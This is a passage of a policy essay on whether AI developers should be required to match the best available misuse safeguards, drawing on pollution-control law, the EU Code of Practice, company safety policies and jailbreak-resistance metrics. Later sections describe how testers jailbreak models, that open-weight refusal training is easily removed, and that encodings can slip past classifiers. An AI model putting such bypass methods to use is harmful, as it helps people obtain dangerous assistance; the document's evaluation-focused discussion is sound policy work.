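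The American floors for toxic air pollutants also coincided with large cuts. EPA issued limits for coal- and oil-fired power plants in 2012, and by 2017 the industry's mercury emissions were about 86 percent below their 2010 level. Some of the drop came from cheap natural gas, which helped reduce coal-fired generation by about a third over the same period, but emissions per unit of coal power also fell by nearly 80 percent. The closure of the dirtiest plants and state mercury rules contributed to that decline, though controls fitted to meet the federal limits probably account for the largest part. EPA applied the formula only once, which suggests that a BAT rule can do a lot of good by bringing laggards up to existing practice, even if the limit is never tightened again.

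### What the scrubber patents show

The best evidence on innovation concerns scrubbers, which spray a chemical such as limestone into a power plant's exhaust to remove sulphur dioxide. London power stations had them from 1926, yet in 1971 only three commercial units were running at American power plants. The 1970 Clean Air Act led to national limits for new plants, based on the best proven technology. Utilities challenged the limits in court, arguing that scrubbers were unproven. EPA then paid for three prototype scrubbers at a Kentucky power station, partly to show that the technology behind its rule would work.

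*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces the development of scrubbers using patents, research budgets, conference papers, operating records and interviews. Inventors filed at most four relevant American patents a year before 1970 and at least 76 a year from then on. The number of American firms selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

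Government research money had been available since 1955 and seems to have mattered less. In a simple regression on 1,237 patents, the timing of new laws and rules explained 64 percent of the variation in patenting. In a broader set of 2,681 patents, the timing of laws explained 39 percent and public research spending only 4 percent. The researchers had to decide when inventors' response to each law began and ended, and they counted a failed 1987 bill as an event, so the 64 and 39 percent figures may overstate the effect of regulation. The jump in patenting around 1970 doesn't depend on those choices.

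Scrubbers also got cheaper and better. Operating costs fell 17 percent each time the total amount of power generated with scrubbers doubled. The capital cost of a standard unit halved in about twenty years, and by 1989 the best new scrubbers removed 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide. A stricter rule in 1979 required most new coal plants to remove 70 to 90 percent, depending on their coal. Patents for washing sulphur out of coal before burning it then fell sharply, because commercial washing removed less than 30 percent. Researchers turned to cheaper "dry" scrubbers.

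*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001, published in a journal in 2003) examines whether the inventions made the air cleaner. It compares scrubbers installed under the old rules, which required plants to remove 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, with those installed after Congress replaced that requirement with tradable permits. Under the new system, a plant needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted and could sell any it didn't use. A plant could therefore earn money by using a better scrubber, whereas before 1990 it gained nothing by removing more than 90 percent.

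Popp matched patents to 180 scrubbers by building a running stock of knowledge for each year:

knowledge in year t = sum over all past years of [patents granted s years earlier × e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1)))]

The first exponential reduces the weight of old patents as better ones replace them. The bracket after it increases the weight of new patents as they gradually spread, so a patent counts most about four years after its grant, at roughly 0.48 of its full value. Popp then estimated how this stock of patents affected the share of sulphur dioxide that new scrubbers removed, controlling for the price of low-sulphur coal and the rules each plant faced.

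Patents from before 1990 had almost no effect on removal. A year's worth, about 71 patents, raised it by about 0.02 percentage points four years later. A year's worth from the permit era, about 66 patents, raised it by 1.58 points. Assuming that ideas spread more slowly, so that patents from the 1970s would have their main effect in the 1990s, made little difference to these results.

Four years after it was granted, the average older patent reduced a scrubber's annual operating costs by about $4,077, against an average of $3.05 million. Popp values that saving at about $6 million across 174 scrubbers over thirty years, compared with about $1.5 million in research costs per invention. The old rule therefore encouraged worthwhile inventions, but mostly ones that made it cheaper to reach 90 percent removal.

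Only 17 percent of the scrubbers installed under the 90 percent rule exceeded it, and 44 percent met it exactly. In the permit era, 73 percent removed at least 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide, but that group contains only 26 scrubbers. Railway deregulation had also made low-sulphur coal cheap, so plants that needed only modest cuts could change fuel, and those that still bought scrubbers had good reason to buy powerful ones. The law also gave extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90 percent. Buyers' choices may therefore explain part of the improvement that Popp attributes to new patents.

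This also helps reconcile Popp with Taylor and colleagues, who think the record doesn't support the idea that permit trading is better for innovation. Most of the gains in scrubber cost and performance came before 1990, under the old rules. A 95 percent scrubber was on the market by 1989, but a plant that needed only 90 percent had little reason to buy one. The law required EPA to review its standards for new plants every four years, yet the 90 percent requirement stayed in place until Congress repealed it. EPA would have been using the ratchet as intended if it had raised the requirement when the better scrubbers appeared.

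Neither study shows what would have happened if the limit had tightened after every advance. Popp tested a fixed limit, and notes that tightening it each time may discourage firms from making advances at all. Firms can act on that incentive together, as German carmakers did when they agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond the legal requirement. Scrubber innovation had some protection from this problem because specialist suppliers developed many of the scrubbers and profited when a rule forced utilities to buy them. AI developers mostly build their own safeguards, so a developer that invents a better one might get nothing from a stricter rule except a new obligation.

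### Do BAT rules waste money and freeze technology?

Ackerman and Stewart made the best-known case against BAT in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985) and restated it in 1988. They argued that uniform limits ignore differences between plants in compliance costs and in the harm their pollution does. They said the rules are tougher on new plants, which keeps old ones running, and on profitable industries, because those can afford them. Regulators have to master the engineering of hundreds of industries, and companies often find it cheaper to fight a limit in court than to meet it. They also argued that the rules spread existing technology but do little to encourage anything better.

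They wanted tradable pollution permits instead. They reviewed twelve studies of air pollution. Seven found that conventional regulation cost more than four times as much as the cheapest way of getting the same result, four found that it cost about 75 percent more, and one found that it cost 7 percent more. Most of these studies were computer models that compared real rules with an ideal no actual programme would reach, so the true savings would be smaller. Still, the sulphur programme supported their general point. Early forecasts put permits at $250 to $350 a ton, but the price fell to around $100, and more than half of the 1995 reductions came from changing fuel. Congress's 1977 scrubber requirement, meant partly to protect miners of high-sulphur coal, was clearly wasteful.

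Critics were also right about old plants. After the 1979 rule, utilities had an incentive to keep existing plants running instead of building new ones, so they bought fewer scrubbers than expected. Critics are only partly right that BAT freezes technology. Costs fell, new designs appeared and suppliers entered the market, but the performance of newly installed scrubbers levelled off near the legal minimum.

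Latin's *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* (1985) defended uniform standards. Ackerman and Stewart describe him as arguing that the existing system produces real improvements and that regulators could not manage more finely tuned schemes. Wagner's *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000) also defended such standards, arguing that they are easier to issue and enforce, treat firms even-handedly, adapt well, and can encourage new technology. She thought they should be the foundation of environmental law, with other approaches refining them.

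The history of regulating toxic air pollutants supports what Latin and Wagner say about writing rules. In the twenty years before Congress introduced the floors in 1990, EPA regulated only seven such pollutants. In a little over a decade afterwards, it covered more than 150 categories of industrial sources. The court record is less favorable, since eight years passed between the brick-kiln ruling and the replacement rule. Wagner's claim about adaptability has the least support, given the dates in the water rules.

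Permit trading would work poorly for AI safeguards. Removing a ton of sulphur dioxide at one plant can roughly make up for emitting a ton at another, but strong safeguards on one model don't make up for weak ones on another of similar ability, because an attacker can choose the less protected one. Ackerman and Stewart's point about unequal costs still applies to AI, since a small developer may have to spend far more per customer than a large one to reach the same level of protection.

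To keep firms inventing, Taylor and colleagues suggest reviewing standards about every five years, with the expectation that they will rise as technology improves. The water rules show that scheduled reviews aren't enough if the old limit stays in place when the regulator does nothing. A regulator could instead make a better result that passes the feasibility test the new reference level on a fixed date, unless it publishes its reasons for refusing. Firms could still challenge the new level.

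## Do any AI rules or company policies already require matching the best safeguards?

No AI law yet requires developers to match the best available misuse safeguards. The closest thing is a voluntary European code, whose signatories promise to keep their testing and planning at the "state of the art" but make a vaguer promise about the safeguards themselves. Anthropic has promised to catch up with better-protected competitors in some circumstances, while other developers have written clauses that let them do less if a rival does less.

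### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 55 does not set a similar state-of-the-art requirement for mitigation, which includes misuse safeguards.

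Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to fill in the details of the EU AI Act, and the Commission released it in July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool and a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations in other countries. A company can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, though following the Code isn't conclusive evidence. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to satisfy the Act some other way. According to the Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

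The chapter's glossary ranks safety methods at three levels. "Best practice" is whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. The highest level is more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. A developer could therefore follow every practice its competitors agree on and still fall short of the state of the art, because one of them may have moved ahead of the consensus.

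Recital (a), part of the chapter's preamble, comes closest to a general duty to match the best safeguards. In it, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. No developer can conclusively rule out misuse of a highly capable model with second-best safeguards, so the recital seems to point most of them towards the best methods available. But "often" is imprecise, and a recital guides how people read the commitments without creating a new one.

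The commitments themselves use the phrase unevenly.

| Part of the chapter | What signatories must produce | Required standard |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | A safety framework, kept up to date | State of the art when created, and at least that after updates |
| Measure 3.2 | Evaluations of the model | At least state of the art |
| Measures 3.3 and 3.4 | Models and estimates of the risk | At least state-of-the-art methods |
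| Measure 4.1 | Criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable | "Appropriate", chosen and justified by the signatory |
| Measure 5.1 | Misuse safeguards and other safety mitigations | "Appropriate", including "sufficiently robust" against attack |
| Measure 6.2 | Security against theft and unauthorised access | "Appropriate" to a goal the signatory sets, with a list of expected measures |

Measure 5.1 governs misuse safeguards. It requires signatories to make them robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaks, taking into account how they release the model. It lists eight examples of safeguards, including filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse and limiting early access to vetted users. The measure doesn't require signatories to use any of these or to consider what other developers have achieved.

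### Does the Code require the best safeguards anyway?

A regulator would have some support for reading a matching duty into Measure 5.1. Besides recital (a), there is recital (i), which calls for interpreting every commitment in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The framework that signatories must keep state of the art also has to describe the mitigations they use and plan to use. It would be odd to call a framework state of the art if it planned for safeguards that everyone knew were inferior.

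The wording of the measures supports the opposite reading. The drafters wrote "at least state-of-the-art" into three consecutive measures on evaluating and estimating risk, but used "appropriate" for safeguards. The glossary makes this difference less likely to be accidental, because it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something beyond it. A signatory may therefore use ordinary best practice if that is sufficient for the purpose. This is probably the better reading, although a signatory relying on it would have to explain how it fits with recital (a).

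Suppose developers A, B and C from the earlier example all sign the Code, and their safeguards let through 2, 10 and 40 percent of attacks on a common test. C has to test its model with state-of-the-art methods, so it should discover that 40 percent of attacks get through. It then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it wrote itself, with a safety margin for the chance that attackers get round its safeguards. If C's model can provide little information about pathogens, 40 percent may be acceptable. If the model could help someone build a weapon, C must strengthen its safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. None of these steps depends on A's 2 percent, so C could justify letting through 10 or 5 percent of attacks without mentioning A.

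Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, a signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after putting the model on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. The Code's examples of such grounds are a change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss involving its own or a similar model, new capabilities, and safeguards that have become less effective. These all concern greater risk or weaker safeguards, and a competitor's better classifier isn't among them. However, the list is only illustrative, and a framework that ignored a major advance would eventually stop being state of the art.

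This annual check is still much faster than the reviews in pollution law. The framework must be at least state of the art after each update, so a signatory can't leave an old one in place, as EPA did with many of its water limits. The weakness is that this duty applies to a document, so a company can describe an excellent process for choosing safeguards and then choose mediocre ones, if it can argue that they are sufficient.

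Signatories do have to give the Commission's AI Office much of the information it would need to compare their safeguards. Before release, each one must submit a report that lists its safety mitigations, explains how they satisfy Measure 5.1 and states their limitations. The report must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers elicit its full capabilities. An official with reports from A, B and C could see that C's safeguards were far weaker, though the Code doesn't specify what she should do about it. Recital (f) adds that better methods deserve consideration for "wider adoption", but it doesn't specify who should consider them or by when.

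One part of the Code lowers a developer's duty by comparing its model with others. Commitment 6, on protecting a model from theft, doesn't apply if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Guarding the weaker model closely would achieve little when a thief could get a better one free. The Code contains no such exemption for misuse safeguards, so a developer can't avoid Measure 5.1 altogether by pointing to a competitor's unprotected model. The developer may still study the capabilities of other models on the market when it estimates how much its own model adds to the risk.

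### Two European meanings of "state of the art"

The Commission has also used "state of the art" in a much less demanding sense. In 2023 it asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In its standardisation request, the Commission described the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that people in the field accept as good practice and that is based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. Under this definition, the state of the art need not include the latest research if that research is still experimental or technically immature.

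The Code defines state of the art as going beyond best practice, while the standardisation request equates it with accepted good practice. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to the request, since they require providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. The two definitions cover different products, so they don't strictly conflict. However, the Act allows European standards to replace the Code as the usual way of showing compliance for general-purpose models. If the standards bodies used their own definition in those standards, the required level could fall from the most advanced practice to generally accepted practice without anyone voting to lower it.

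German lawyers have dealt with this difference for decades. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court decided a case about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. A lower court had asked whether the Atomic Energy Act left too much to the officials who license reactors. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act and compared three formulas that German statutes used to tie a legal duty to technical progress.

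The least demanding formula is the "generally recognised rules of technology". It is easy to apply because officials and judges need only find out what most practitioners think. The court observed that under this formula the law always lags behind new developments.

A statute can instead refer to the "state of technology". The law can then require methods at the front of technical development before they are generally recognized. Officials can't simply follow the majority of experts. They have to examine the experts' disagreements and decide for themselves what is technically necessary, suitable and avoidable. German law on industrial emissions uses this formula, which is the closest of the three to a BAT rule.

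The Atomic Energy Act goes further and refers to the "state of science and technology". An operator must take whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, and if those precautions aren't yet technically possible, the authority must refuse the licence. But the court accepted that some risk would always remain, and that citizens have to bear uncertainties beyond the threshold of practical reason.

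The choice of formula would make a large difference to an AI developer. Suppose most developers run classifiers that read text, and developers A and B also run classifiers on the model's internal activations. Suppose also that a university group has published a defence that works well in the laboratory, but nobody has used it in a product.

| Formula | What C would have to do |
|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Run text classifiers, as most developers do |
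| State of technology | Add activation-based classifiers, since A and B have shown that they work in practice |
| State of science and technology | Use the laboratory defence too if scientists consider it necessary, or keep the model off the market |

The standardisation request belongs near the top of that table. The Code's "state of the art" fits the middle row better, although its reference to the forefront of research might cover the university's method. Commitment 4 partly resembles the nuclear formula, since a signatory may not go ahead with an unacceptable risk even if no better safeguard exists. But a signatory, unlike a nuclear operator, largely decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

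The Kalkar comparison also shows why the vague phrase has some appeal to lawmakers. The constitutional judges thought that fixed technical rules in the Atomic Energy Act would hinder protection because they would become outdated, while an open term lets the duty change as knowledge advances. But somebody then has to decide what the term currently means, usually while experts and companies are arguing about it.

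As of early December 2026, no published enforcement decision had depended on the meaning of "state of the art" in the EU Code, so how strictly the phrase binds providers is still a matter of interpreting the text. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to add mitigations or withdraw the model.

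### Negligence and state law in the United States

American courts have long refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in New York in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a gale sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio that could pick up the weather forecast, and other tugs that heard it took shelter. Hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time, but a good set was cheap and reasonably reliable. Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". By the same logic, a developer sued over a misuse disaster couldn't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors' safeguards were just as weak. One competitor's success with a better safeguard would be useful evidence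 that the precaution was available and affordable. But the developer wouldn't have a duty to match the best safeguard, because the court would ask only what a reasonable developer would have done given the cost and the danger. The court would also consider this only after somebody had been hurt and had managed to connect the injury to the model.

The frontier AI laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) don't require developers to match one another's safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain in it how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which are practices the industry already agrees on. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises more has more to lose. New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's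 law, and it takes much the same approach. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing these three state measures into federal law and then barring states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The federal law would also lack a matching requirement unless Congress added one.

### What developers have promised about their competitors

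No law requires developers to match the best safeguards, so the most specific wording is in their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Appendix A makes some of the company's promises depend on its competitors and distinguishes three scenarios.

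In one scenario, Anthropic is well ahead of its competitors in capability and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. It promises to delay development or release until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but the promise lapses if rivals catch up. The promise therefore applies when it is easiest to keep, because a company that is far ahead has time to wait.

In another scenario, the other leading developers already have strong protections, and Anthropic would hold itself to a similarly high standard. The usual excuse for weaker protections, that careless competitors would gain an advantage, would not apply.

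The remaining scenario, "general upleveling", most resembles a BAT rule. It covers the ordinary case where a competitor has better protections than Anthropic in some respect. Anthropic promises, subject to conditions, to raise its own protections in response, but it doesn't promise to delay a model while it does so.

Without a duty to delay, the promise has no real deadline. Suppose B had made it, and B's safeguards let through 10 percent of attacks while A's let through 2 percent. B could release its next model, and perhaps the one after that, at 10 percent while it worked on the problem. B would also decide for itself whether A's safeguards were better and whether it had caught up. A regulator's ratchet would need an outside judge and a lead time, and general upleveling has neither. Still, general upleveling includes the main principle of a BAT rule, which is unusual among company policies.

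The clause may not have required Anthropic to improve its misuse safeguards much so far. Claude Fable 5 was already among the leaders in FAR.AI's tests, so Anthropic had little to match on that measure. The same promise would require more of a developer near the bottom of the ranking.

### Clauses that loosen the duty

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards for models that reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability, but it allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements in a given area if another developer released a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. In biology, for example, a model reached the High level if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

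The clause set four conditions. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that the rival's release had changed the risks. It also had to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Finally, it had to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Such a clause makes some sense, because attackers can switch to C's less protected model while A's safeguards still inconvenience honest biologists. But this reasoning often fails. Attackers don't always know which model is weakest, and C's model may be worse at the dangerous task. A government may also force C to fix or withdraw its model, in which case A would have weakened its safeguards just before they became useful again.

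OpenAI's limits are real constraints, but the requirement to stay more protective than the rival compares OpenAI with the careless developer, while a BAT rule would compare it with the best one. With C at 40 percent, A could in principle move from 2 percent to 30 and still satisfy that requirement, provided it also judged that the change added little to the overall risk. The weaker C's safeguards are, the easier it is to make that judgment. If B had the same clause, it could move to 30 percent as well, and C alone would have lowered the whole group's safeguards. Public acknowledgement is probably the strongest of the four limits in practice, because few companies would want to announce that they had weakened their defences against biological weapons.

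Anthropic once had a similar clause. Its policy that took effect in October 2024 let it lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It set no conditions comparable to OpenAI's four. Under its framework from the same month, Meta considered competitors earlier, when assessing whether a model was dangerous at all. Its test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which depended partly on the help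 people could already get elsewhere.

| Policy | What a competitor has to do | Effect on the developer's own duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Have better protections | Rises, subject to conditions and with no duty to delay |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards | May fall, with public acknowledgement |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May fall, within four limits |
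| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | May fall, with no stated limits |
| Meta, February 2025 | Already provide the same dangerous help | The model may not count as posing a critical risk |

California's SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer that breaks its published framework. But a developer whose framework allows it to weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival can do so without breaking it. An EU signatory has less room to weaken its safeguards, since they must remain appropriate and the risks acceptable whatever its competitors do.

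Companies can also change any of these promises whenever they want. In less than two years, Anthropic replaced a clause that could lower its safeguards with one that could raise them, and nothing prevents a change in the other direction. A competitor deciding whether to spend a year on better classifiers can't count on a rival's voluntary clause still being in place when the year ends.

### The White House accord

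On September 29, 2026, six companies made joint promises at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The version that President Trump posted online was titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI.

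The two-page accord describes four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) covers in the most detail. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop the models from hacking into systems. A separate internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess them too. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

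None of these layers requires a company to match the best safeguards. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work, and can conclude that they do even if a competitor's work far better. The signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, which places the duty on each company separately. Deutscher adds that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices.

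It has no legal force either. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing them. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the document in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation. But he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

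The part of the accord most relevant to a BAT rule is the companies' agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They also allowed that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. If A explained at one of these meetings how it got down to 2 percent, B and C would at least learn what was possible. But a practice that all six companies have to accept is likely to be one that the slowest of them can already manage. In the terms of the Kalkar decision, that would be a generally recognised rule of technology.

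## Can AI safeguards be compared well enough to say which is best?

Testers can tell well-defended AI models from poorly defended ones, but they can't yet reliably say which of the well-defended models is best. A BAT rule depends on that comparison, because a regulator has to show that one developer's safeguards are ahead, and by roughly how much, before it orders other developers to catch up. Those developers will have a strong incentive to dispute the finding.

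### How long an expert needs to break a model

One measure is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used it to compare two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

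Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. In both, the expert had to find an attack that made the model answer a high share of requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the institute didn't get its 40-fold figure by accepting a less effective attack on the earlier system. But the institute tested each system only once, so luck or the skill of a particular tester may explain part of the gap. The direction of the change is easier to believe than its size, because the expert had to invent a new attack to break the later system. The institute also warns that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

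Progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, while others took many hours to jailbreak. The same model could be well defended against biological misuse and poorly defended against other kinds, since developers may build a monitoring model for only one kind of misuse. Safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also broke quickly. A user can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any monitor, and the developer can't patch copies that have already been downloaded. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, including the strongest.

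More capable models weren't reliably better defended. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard capability test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the differences come mostly from how much effort companies put into building, testing and deploying their defences. If so, developers with weak defences could improve them by putting in more effort, as a BAT rule assumes. But a regulator couldn't base a legal duty on these results, because the institute didn't name the two systems and says it wasn't trying to compare developers.

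*Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators were still able to bypass the safeguards of four major AI platforms in late 2026. The investigators, from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. Because all four platforms failed, this pass-or-fail result cannot be used to rank them.

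### What other measures capture and miss

The attack success rate on a fixed test is easy to measure and repeat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, lists such rates for 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Each rate is the chance that a single attempt gets through. For help with chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

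A serious attacker won't stop after one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51 percent chance of getting through at least once against Astra, and about a 95 percent chance against Neon. The fourfold gap on one attempt would shrink to less than twofold. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defence that stops one attack tends to stop similar ones, and the developer may close the attacker's account. The true figures could therefore be much lower, but a single-attempt rate still doesn't show how well either model would resist a persistent attacker.

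The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak reflects persistence and ingenuity, but it is expensive to collect and measures only the effort of finding the jailbreak the first time. Once an expert publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the next person can copy it in minutes. When the experts fail, the measure gives only a minimum, such as "more than 40 hours".

FAR.AI's dollar figures have the same limitation. The $14,000 minimum that Timm and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how many attacks they tried, and zero successes in 1,000 attempts is statistically consistent with a true success rate of nearly 4 in 1,000, so the minimum can't show which model's safeguards are stronger. All the dollar figures also assume FAR.AI's toolkit, which makes them a better guide to relative difficulty than to real prices.

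Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, draw on a wider range of attackers than any one testing team. But the number of reports depends on the reward, who may take part and how well known the programme is. A developer that pays nothing may receive no reports and so look secure. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks, so most of the industry has no results to compare. Gleave adds that companies dispute how severe the reported flaws are and set their own timetables for fixing them.

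The added computing cost matters for the feasibility test, since a safeguard that checks every message costs money even when every user is honest. This cost is usually expressed as a percentage of the cost of running the model, which can mislead. Suppose a classifier costs 0.2 cents per conversation. It adds 2 percent to the cost of a model that needs 10 cents per conversation and 20 percent to one that needs 1 cent. The developer of the cheaper model would look far less efficient despite running the same safeguard.

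### The trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing honest users

A classifier typically scores each message for how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests it blocks out of caution a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. Because developers can choose different thresholds, two products with equally good classifiers can have very different attack success rates.

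Suppose testers try developers A and B at three settings each:

| Harmless requests refused | Attacks that get past A | Attacks that get past B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 10% |
| 3% | 7% | 7% |
| 6% | 2% | 5% |

In the earlier example, A's product lets through 2 percent of attacks and B's lets through 10 percent, but A has chosen its strictest setting and B its most permissive. If each could refuse no more than 1 percent of harmless requests, A would let through 14 percent of attacks and B 10 percent, so neither company has the better safeguards at every setting. A regulator's cap on false refusals would therefore protect honest users and also decide which company sets the standard. With a cap of 1 percent, B would lead and the reference level would be 10 percent of attacks let through. With a cap of 6 percent, A would lead and the reference level would be 2 percent.

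The choice of setting also involves a judgment about harm. Suppose each developer receives 100,000 harmless biology requests and 100 attacks a day. A refuses 6,000 harmless requests and lets 2 attacks through, while B refuses 1,000 and lets 10 through. A stops eight more attacks but refuses 5,000 more harmless requests, or 625 for each additional attack stopped. That could be easily justified if the attacks concern a pandemic virus, and excessive if they concern malware that anyone can already buy.

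Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines both rates in one score. The company, which tests and ranks AI models, gives each model harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The index gives more weight to refusing the harmful requests because the harms are so grave. A single score is convenient for buyers, but its weighting determines how many refusals of harmless requests are acceptable to avoid one attack, and a regulator would have to defend that choice in public. Publishing both rates would at least leave the choice visible. A regulator could also ask developers to adjust their safeguards until they refuse the same share of harmless requests, and only then run the attacks. This is easy with a classifier, whose threshold can be changed, but much harder with refusal training, because the model would have to be trained further.

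Measuring false refusals is a separate problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a test with harmless but sensitive prompts, which a model should answer, and toxic ones, which it should refuse. The released version detects refusals by looking for typical phrases, so it could miss a polite but useless answer. An older test of 450 prompts includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks it as saturated, which generally means that leading models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

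The measured refusal rate can vary greatly with the choice of harmless requests. A model that refuses 6 percent of a virologist's questions may refuse almost none of the requests for recipes and emails that make up most ordinary use. A developer defending its safeguards will prefer to quote the rate across all traffic.

### Why scores from different testers don't compare

The UK institute broke the safeguards on every system it tested up to late 2025, while Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI couldn't find a universal jailbreak for two models in July 2026. These results don't conflict, because the models were different and the FAR.AI team deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a target's responses. The team used fixed prompts with at most a scripted follow-up, whereas the institute's experts could spend hours on one system.

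Skill makes a large difference even within one study, as FAR.AI's random and handmade attacks showed. Budget also matters, because a team that stops after a day will miss what another finds in a week.

The safeguards a test covers depend on the tester's access. If a developer promises not to ban a tester's account, the test leaves out account monitoring. If the tester downloads an open-weight model, the test leaves out any classifier the developer runs on its own servers. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, and closed ones through the developer's own service, to imitate what a motivated person could do. This is reasonable, but such a person could also cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusal training, so a good score for an open-weight model probably overstates its protection.

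Knowledge of the defence helps an attacker too. Someone who knows that a classifier can't read a particular encoding can start there instead of trying dozens of others. A tester who works closely with a developer may have this advantage, and the model would then look weaker than one attacked by someone without that knowledge.

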